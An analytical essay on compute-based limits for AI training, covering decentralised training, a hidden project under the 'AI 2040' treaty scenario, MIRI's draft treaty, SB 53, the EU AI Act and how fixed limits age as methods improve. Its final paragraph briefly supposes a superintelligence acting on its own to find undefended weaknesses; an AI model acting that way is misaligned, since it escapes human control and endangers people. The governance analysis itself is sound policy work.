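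*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this kind of pooling from the practice of the largest companies, which split runs between their own data centres because power is scarce. The biggest runs already draw well over 100 megawatts, and projections for 2030 reach 5 gigawatts or more. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of dividing a 10-gigawatt run into ten 1-gigawatt blocks. Splitting a run this way hardly weakens chip controls, since each block is enormous and has a known owner.

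Runs that pool many people's chips over the internet are much smaller. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect coordinated the training of INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens using data-centre chips on three continents. That took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. A little over a year later, Covenant AI trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

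Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take another 200-fold increase. If growth continued at the pace between those two runs, roughly 5x a year, that would happen in the second half of 2029, but two runs are weak evidence of a trend. Such projects would at least be hard to keep secret, since the organisers have to attract participants.

### What each amount of hardware can train

The table assumes 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation. It treats each group of chips as a single cluster, which overstates what the chips in the last two rows could do, because they have many owners. Epoch AI converts other chips to H100-equivalents by their 8-bit speed, so their 16-bit speed may differ somewhat from what the H100-equivalent count implies.

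| Chips | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 116 days | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest unmonitored cluster under MIRI's draft treaty | 16 | 6 × 10^22 | 495 years |
| Small cluster | 250 | 10^24 | 32 years |
| Larger cluster | 2,500 | 10^25 | 3.2 years |
| Hidden project in Plan A | 500,000 | 2 × 10^27 | 6 days |
| Chips smuggled to China by the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 2.6 × 10^27 | 4 days |
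| All compute available to China | 2.8 million | 1.1 × 10^28 | 25 hours |

MIRI counts 8-bit operations, which an H100 performs twice as fast as 16-bit ones. At that speed and 50% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10^24 FLOP and about 200 years to perform 10^26.

Nobody would sensibly start a run that takes decades, because someone who waited for better methods would overtake it. Suppose efficiency improves k-fold each year and a run can't adopt new methods once it has begun. A run that lasts L years and ends on a fixed date then achieves an amount proportional to:

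L × k^(−L)

This is greatest when L is 1 ÷ ln(k) years, which is 11 months at 3x a year and under 7 months at 6x. Epoch AI similarly finds economic reasons not to train for longer than about nine months. The years in the last column therefore show how far out of reach 10^26 FLOP is, and aren't realistic schedules.

### The hidden project in Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario that sets out Plan A, estimates what a hidden project could do under a treaty. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They move their chips into data centres that the other side can inspect and make all AI research public. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

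Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the scenario's estimate that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Most of those are in giant data centres, and inspectors would find the rest through sales records.

The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so 1.5% would be 3 million. If the missing chips are 1.5% of China's alone, and China still has around an eighth of the world's compute, 375,000 would be missing. In a LessWrong discussion of the scenario, a co-author describes a hidden Chinese project with about 500,000. Smugglers had probably brought more than that into China by the end of 2025.

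A project using 500,000 H100-equivalents would still be very large. The Decoder reported that the world's AI chips drew over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, so a project of that size would draw about 330 megawatts with chips of that generation. Newer chips would need less power.

At 40% utilisation, the project performs 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. It would take 87 days to perform the 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP that Nesov guesses Anthropic's next frontier model will need. If somebody discovered how to train AI with the 10^24 FLOP that a brain performs in 30 years, the project could complete a training run in 83 minutes.

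### Why its authors expect it to fall behind

Despite this, the authors calculate that the hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. One reader worked out from the scenario that the project would reach superintelligence in about 2044, whereas companies racing without a treaty would get there in 2031. The reader could not understand why the project would take over ten years to do one year's work when it could read everyone else's research.

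In the discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the author replies that compute is a key driver of progress and the hidden project has very little. About half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents would be used for AI research and development, 200 times what the project has.

A rough check is possible with a formula that Greenblatt, who co-wrote the scenario, devised and Tadepalli applied to Anthropic. In it, research compute has an exponent of 0.45. With the same labour and 200 times less compute, progress is 11 times slower, so a year's work takes 11 years. This compares the project with the whole world, which may be too harsh. Compared with a single company that has a fifth of the world's research compute, the project would be only about five times slower. But if AI does most of the research, having fewer chips also means having less labour, which slows the project further.

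The project could make up for some of this by copying every published method. The authors therefore want permitted AI to improve mainly through more chips and less through better algorithms, since a hidden project can't copy a data centre. They also think the authorities would very likely discover a project of this size eventually.

### Objections to the estimate

One commenter on the scenario thinks researchers will probably find and publish a learning algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, as Byrnes expects. The project's shortage of chips would then hardly matter, so the commenter would restrict the publication of AI research. Another points out that even if only the American and Chinese governments knew the algorithm, each could run it secretly, and they are the most able to hide large projects.

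Other participants doubt that such an algorithm is close, and one estimates that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. The evidence for such figures is weak. Astral Codex Ten accepts that the plan has a time limit in any case. Once someone can train dangerous AI on a university laboratory's hardware, two countries that don't trust each other can't make a reliable deal, because anyone could be hiding a few supercomputers.

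Some critics would rather restrict the supply of chips than try to slow research. One suggests destroying many existing chips and the factories that make them. One of the scenario's authors replies that 100,000 hidden chips would give their owner little advantage under Plan A, because everyone else would have far more compute, but might give a large advantage if the world had given up advanced chips.

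In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of that year's Claude models took under 10^26 FLOP to train, which led backslashN to ask whether unmonitored compute would soon be dangerous or already was. The lower training figure makes little difference for a project that can do 10^26 FLOP in six days, but it matters more for clusters of a few thousand chips. The disclosure doesn't cover models that Anthropic hasn't released, including one from November 2026 that 机器之心 describes as a marked improvement on Fable 5.2.

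The disclosure is a bigger problem for the argument that the hidden project would fall behind. If better methods drive more of AI progress than the authors assumed, having 200 times less compute is less of a handicap. If the exponent on compute in Greenblatt's formula were 0.25 instead of 0.45, the project would be less than four times slower. It would also gain more from everyone else's published research.

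One commenter had already argued that the plan depends on frontier AI continuing to need a lot of compute, and that any change in this should be the plan's main warning sign. That seems right, and the warning sign should include how much progress researchers make with a fixed number of chips, which the size of the largest training run wouldn't show.

### How long a gap lasts

A treaty that keeps the number of uncontrolled chips fixed still gets weaker as algorithms improve. If the compute requirement falls k-fold each year, the gap closes after t years, when k^t equals the original gap, so:

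years = ln(gap) ÷ ln(k)

A thousandfold gap closes in 6.3 years if it shrinks by a factor of 3 each year, and in 3.9 years if it shrinks by a factor of 6. The table applies the formula to a capability that initially takes 10^28 FLOP, assuming each cluster trains for 116 days.

| Uncontrolled cluster | Compute gap | Years at 3x a year | Years at 6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 156,000 | 10.9 | 6.7 |
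| 250 | 10,000 | 8.4 | 5.1 |
| 2,500 | 1,000 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| 25,000 | 100 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 500,000 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

A tenfold error in the size of the cluster changes the answer by only about two years at 3x a year, so a regulator can tolerate a fairly rough estimate of uncontrolled compute. The upper end of Epoch AI's interval for smuggled chips is 5.5 times the lower end, which changes the answer by about a year and a half.

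Growth in uncontrolled hardware shortens these times. If the stock of this hardware grew 2.5x a year, as the computing power of new chips does, a thousandfold gap would close in 3.4 years instead of 6.3. An agreement that cut off new supplies would lengthen the times, because old chips fail. One commenter on *AI 2040* believes that most GPUs break after about five years. If a fifth of the remaining chips failed each year, the gap would take 7.9 years to close.

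Slowing research helps more than finding extra chips. Another commenter doubts that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. Even that slowdown, with methods improving 3x every two years instead of every year, would make a thousandfold gap last 12.6 years instead of 6.3. To gain as much time by finding chips, the authorities would have to shrink the largest uncontrolled cluster from 2,500 H100s to two or three.

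## Setting compute limits when the requirement is unknown

A government that wants to limit training runs has to set the limit before anyone knows how much compute a dangerous model takes. Limits in current laws and proposals range from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. They differ partly because people make different guesses about the danger, but the consequences of crossing them also vary, from extra paperwork to a ban.

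### Limits in force and proposed

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the highest limit, at 10^26 FLOP, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of models above that limit must publish information about the models and report safety incidents, and large developers must also publish a safety framework. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. A federal draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, could override all three, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft adds a revenue threshold and fines of up to $1 million a day, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft's sponsors released it for comment before introducing it in Congress.

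The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP could pose a "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, protect it against theft, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025.

Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, but in June 2026 it began to recommend 10^25. IT之家 reports that McCandlish thinks a 10^26 limit alone can miss capable models and says the limit had already left an incident involving Hugging Face outside the rules. Anthropic's (2026) *Advanced AI Framework* adds a test of developer size, covering only developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

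The lowest limits are in a draft treaty from MIRI, presented in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to work on AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

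| Rule | Limit | What crossing it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Public reports and incident reporting | In force |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notification, testing, risk reduction and security | In force |
| Anthropic's framework | 10^25 FLOP and a large developer | Published tests, outside evaluation, and possibly a block on release | Proposal |
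| MIRI's draft treaty | 10^22 FLOP | Approval in advance and monitoring | Proposal |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10^23 FLOP of post-training | Ban | Proposal |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10^24 FLOP | Ban | Proposal |

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that this is about a hundredth of the compute leading models take, so the rules would burden small developers and favour rich ones. His comparison assumes that leading models take around 10^27 FLOP, which looks too high now that Anthropic has put most of its 2026 models below 10^26.

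Sacks has a stronger argument when he says that a bill Anthropic wrote will "eventually" cover much of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). Renting the chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $21 million, and the price falls as chips improve. The size test in Anthropic's June framework would exempt a startup that paid for one such run, so a bill with the same test would address most of his objection.

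If a reporting limit is too high, the government learns less about some models but can still act. In June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. A treaty that bans dangerous training has less room for error, because if its limit is too high, someone can build a dangerous model without breaking the rules.

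### How MIRI arrived at 10^24

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the agreement limits compute. MIRI would prefer to limit abilities directly, but developers learn what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late to contain it. They can estimate the training compute before they start.

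MIRI starts from the fact that nobody knows how much compute superintelligence takes. It doesn't think scaling laws can be used to work it out, so it calls its limits a gamble. It is betting that 10^24 FLOP isn't enough with the methods known when the treaty begins, and that 10^22 FLOP isn't enough even with methods developed illegally afterwards.

The estimates from biology make the first bet look fairly good. With Cotra's weights and six years of better algorithms, there is an 8% to 15% chance that 10^25 FLOP is enough for transformative AI, and MIRI's limit is a tenth of that amount, 10^24 FLOP. The second bet looks worse if Byrnes is right that a brain-like method could reach human level with about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The treaty would require approval for a run of that size, but it leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and 16 H100s could finish the run in 36 days.

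MIRI then argues that setting the limit too high is much worse than setting it too low, because a high limit could lead to human extinction, while a low one deprives people of useful AI. It compares setting the limit to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard. MIRI didn't consider the frontier models of the time dangerous in the relevant sense, but it set the limit well below the frontier because companies had already said they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons.

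Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed treaty would have major downsides. It would sacrifice some beneficial AI and the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and create some openings for authoritarian governments.

The treaty would make its limits less burdensome by letting people keep using existing models, including those trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and by allowing exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. People could also continue to post-train existing models with up to 10^23 FLOP. This is generous, since turning DeepSeek-V3 into R1 took only about 6 × 10^22 FLOP if the chips ran at 12% of their peak speed. The treaty also does nothing about dangerous abilities in models anyone can already download.

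Another reason for a low limit is that methods will improve before any treaty takes effect. MIRI imagined a delay of one to two years. If the compute requirement falls 3x a year, a training run of 10^24 FLOP could by then achieve what took 3 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP when MIRI chose the limit.

One reason to set a higher limit is that it would be easier to enforce. MIRI notes that inspectors are much more likely to notice 100,000 chips and a run of 10^26 FLOP than 1,000 chips and a run of 10^24 FLOP. It chose to give this reason little weight, though it admits that authorities probably couldn't reliably monitor clusters of 16 H100s. It hopes that a forbidden run on such a cluster would take so long that somebody would notice.

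MIRI tries to avoid regulating ordinary computing. A hobbyist is unlikely to do a 10^22 FLOP training run by accident, because it would cost about $21,000 in rented H100s and use 250 times as much compute as the nanochat run that matched GPT-2.

A commenter on MIRI's post warned that negotiators may reject a ban at 10^24 because current laws set higher thresholds even for counting a model as frontier. The commenter suspected that legislators chose those thresholds for political reasons rather than through safety analysis, and a reply from MIRI's side agreed that the post could help with the safety analysis.

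### If 10^20 FLOP is enough

Another commenter thinks 10^20 FLOP might be enough for superintelligence, and points out that a single H100 could do that much computing in 27 hours. That assumes the chip runs at its full advertised speed. At 40% utilisation, the computation would take about 69 hours and cost around $210, a few times what it costs to reproduce GPT-2.

No authority could prevent runs as small as 10^20 without supervising nearly every powerful computer in the world. The commenter concludes that a plan shouldn't depend on enforcing such a limit. This seems right however likely the 10^20 figure is. If that little compute is enough once somebody knows the method, bans on runs above 10^24 and above 10^22 would both fail. The choice between them matters only if the requirement is high enough for authorities to find the chips.

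That still leaves some chance, perhaps small, that compute limits can't help at all. Governments would then have to stop people from discovering or spreading the method, or prepare for a world in which many people have it. MIRI's treaty is designed to do the first by restricting research as well as training.

### What each limit leaves uncovered

An example with invented probabilities shows how to compare limits when the requirement is unknown. Suppose a regulator is worried about an ability that no model has yet shown, and makes these guesses about how much compute it would take with today's methods:

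| Compute requirement | Invented probability |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | 2% |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | 5% |
| 10^24 to 10^25 | 8% |
| 10^25 to 10^26 | 15% |
| 10^26 to 10^28 | 30% |
| Above 10^28 | 40% |

A ban on runs above 10^26 FLOP leaves a 30% chance that somebody could train the dangerous model legally. That chance falls to 15% if the limit is 10^25, 7% if it is 10^24, and 2% if it is 10^22.

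Each reduction in the limit provides less protection than it does on paper, because smaller runs are easier to hide. Suppose inspectors would catch 95% of illegal runs between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, 50% of those between 10^24 and 10^25, and only 5% of those between 10^22 and 10^24. Lowering the limit from 10^26 to 10^25 then adds about 14 percentage points of real protection, and lowering it to 10^24 adds another 4. Lowering it further to 10^22 adds only a quarter of a point but restricts many more people.

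Whether the 4 points are worth having depends on how bad the danger is. Suppose that if such a run were possible and nobody stopped it, the chance of catastrophe would be one in ten. Lowering the limit from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP then reduces the chance of catastrophe by 0.4 percentage points, which is worthwhile if the catastrophe would be more than 250 times as bad as giving up every useful model that needs between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Human extinction would easily be that bad, but a wave of automated hacking probably wouldn't. MIRI's low limit therefore makes much more sense to people who share its view of what superintelligence would do.

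### How a fixed limit ages

A limit of 10^24 FLOP permits stronger models every year, because better methods get more out of the same compute. If the requirement falls k-fold each year, then after t years a run at the limit is worth:

10^24 × k^t FLOP with today's methods

After two years, that is 9 × 10^24 FLOP at 3x a year and 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP at 6x. The first figure is more than Z.ai used to train GLM-5, and the second is nearly as much as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

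Opus 4 was the first model that Anthropic released with stricter safeguards against biological weapons. Nesov guesses that it took 7 × 10^25 FLOP to train in May 2025. If that is right and training becomes 3x more efficient each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP in December 2028 would fall just short of matching it. At 6x a year, the run would have about eight times the compute needed to match it.

The next table gives the chance that the requirement lies below each limit, after applying the same ageing to the regulator's invented guesses. It assumes that the probability within each range is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

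| Limit | Today | After two years at 3x a year | After two years at 6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 30% | 44% | 53% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 15% | 29% | 38% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 7% | 15% | 23% |
| 10^22 FLOP | 2% | 4% | 6% |

At 3x a year, two years of progress cancel almost all of the benefit of setting the limit at 10^24 instead of 10^25. A government that expects a treaty to last decades should therefore worry at least as much about the rate of progress as about the initial limit.

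### What critics and defenders of thresholds dispute

In a 2024 paper, the AI researcher Sara Hooker argued that training compute is a poor guide to risk and that thresholds based on it may soon be obsolete. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer from the AI company Cohere, builds on her paper and argues that a model's ability depends on more than compute, that its risk depends on more than ability, and that FLOP is itself a flawed measure.

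A total that counts every FLOP equally understates how much reasoning training improves a model. An article by Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy team gives an example. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, and its reasoning training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. The same amount of extra pretraining would have made hardly any difference.

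A model's training compute total can also leave out computation that went into other models. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the performance of the larger "teacher" model it learned from with 3% of the training compute, but only because somebody had already trained the teacher. Using a stronger model to write training text accounted for about a quarter of the pretraining compute for Microsoft's phi-4. The EU AI Act counts such text generation, while the revoked American executive order did not. Neither accounts for developers giving a model tools for programming or searching the web after training.

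Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend thresholds as a first filter. Models above the threshold would undergo proper tests, and the results would determine which safeguards they need. Heim and Koessler argue that compute is easy to measure, that a developer can estimate it before training, and that outsiders such as cloud companies can check it without seeing the model. A developer who uses less compute to avoid the rules usually also gets a weaker model. The two also think Hooker's criticism gives too little weight to the limited role they propose for thresholds.

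They recommended counting only pretraining compute, because fine-tuning usually added about 1%, and at most 14%, in the cases they knew. A year later, *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), including Heim, recommended counting all computation that directly changes the parameters of a released model. Erben and colleagues wrote that their advice would probably have been different a year earlier, and that the link between pretraining compute and ability had weakened.

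Epoch AI agrees that compute can help identify which models deserve scrutiny. Used as a filter, a compute threshold can miss a few models and still be useful, especially when regulators know who the leading developers are. The criticisms matter much more for a ban, because nobody further tests the models it permits. In response, MIRI proposes restricting research at the same time, so that methods stay roughly constant and compute becomes a better guide to a model's ability.

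### Which way to move a limit

Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to update its compute threshold as technology changes, but whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. Erben and colleagues recommend using it to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If training compute at the frontier grew 4x a year, as it had for over a decade before 2024, a threshold for that purpose would rise from 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in two years. If the compute needed for one fixed dangerous ability fell by a factor of three each year, a threshold meant to catch that ability would have to fall to 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP over the same period, a factor of 144 below the first.

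Heim and Koessler see better algorithms as a reason to lower a compute limit. They say regulators might raise it if models above the limit turn out to be harmless, if cheaper computing brings too many small developers under the rules, or if society becomes better at coping with attacks.

A compute limit that is lowered to keep up with algorithmic progress soon becomes unenforceable. Suppose the limit starts at 10^24 FLOP, which takes 250 H100s 116 days. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 3x a year, the limit would have to drop to 28 H100s running for the same time after two years. If it falls 6x a year, the limit would have to drop to 7. The limit would reach the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored after two and a half years at the slower rate and about 18 months at the faster one, and inspectors would then have to look for training runs on just two servers.

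### Slowing the discovery of better methods

MIRI's proposed treaty tries to slow improvements in training methods by banning research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. Approved training runs could use only algorithms from before the treaty, and inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to find illegal research. If the ban slowed efficiency gains from 3x every year to 3x every two years, then two years after a limit of 10^24 FLOP was set, a training run at that limit could match a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP using the original methods, instead of 9 × 10^24.

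The drawback is a restriction on what scientists may study and publish. It would also be hard to enforce, because experiments in this field can be very small. About half of the pretraining methods in Barnett's study needed no more than eight H100s to develop, so authorities would have to watch people rather than hardware. MIRI adds that enforcement would become harder still if many people had AI that could do the research for them.

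Plan A instead lets AI improve, but mainly through more chips. Suppose the permitted developers increase their effective compute 10x a year. Each year, they could use 5 times as much hardware and double the efficiency of their methods, or double their hardware and make their methods 5 times as efficient. Either way, their effective compute grows 1,000x in three years. A hidden project that copies their methods but has a fixed number of chips gains 8x in the first case and 125x in the second.

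This approach works only if the new chips stay under control. If the same small share of each year's chips went missing, the hidden project's hardware would also grow 5x a year, and the project would improve as fast as everyone else. The approach also needs far more chips and electricity for the same progress, and somebody would have to persuade developers not to use methods that need less compute. Anthropic's disclosure makes that look harder, since a company that gets much of its improvement from algorithms has more to give up.

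### Rules based on ability or size

Rules based on what a model can do don't depend on guessing how much compute a dangerous model needs. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) suggests separate thresholds for separate decisions, such as whether to examine a system, pause its development or allow its release. These thresholds could be based on measured abilities, likely harm or degree of autonomy, as well as compute. Anthropic's framework allows a capability threshold to be added later, in case the compute needed for dangerous models falls.

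These rules work best for deciding whether to release a model. They can't stop somebody from training it, and by the time tests reveal a danger, someone may already have stolen the weights. Tests can also miss abilities that appear only when a user finds the right tools or instructions, and a hidden project wouldn't submit its model for testing.

A company's size is much easier to check. A rule that covers a whole company also avoids arguments about whether to count the compute behind a teacher model or synthetic text, which is why Epoch AI suggests regulating organisations as one alternative. But the $1 billion in Anthropic's spending test would pay for about 38,000 H100s running all year. Renting 250 H100s for a year costs $6.6 million, and 2,500 cost $66 million, so small clusters fall far below the threshold. The rule is a reasonable way to regulate the companies that will probably reach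 a dangerous ability first, but it does not help against a small group that repeats their work later.

A limit could also apply to all of a company's research instead of to single training runs. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies disclose how they divide their compute, that independent auditors check the figures, and that companies then use no more than 15% of it to make models more capable. In their example, a company starts at 64%. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They don't expect that to be enough alone, and want governments to use the year to set up something like Plan A or MIRI's treaty.

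### Preparing for the limit to fail

Defences against biological and computer attacks help no matter how much compute the attacker's model took. The second half of Anthropic's framework recommends public investment in them, including systems to detect outbreaks, medical stockpiles, better-protected infrastructure and the capacity to respond to an attack. These defences are the only remedy discussed here that would still help with some dangers if dangerous AI turned out to need only 10^20 FLOP.

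Such defences cost money whether or not an attack comes, and many take years to build, so governments have to start before they know a limit has failed. Even finished defences would do much less against a superintelligence acting on its own, which could look for weaknesses nobody had prepared for.
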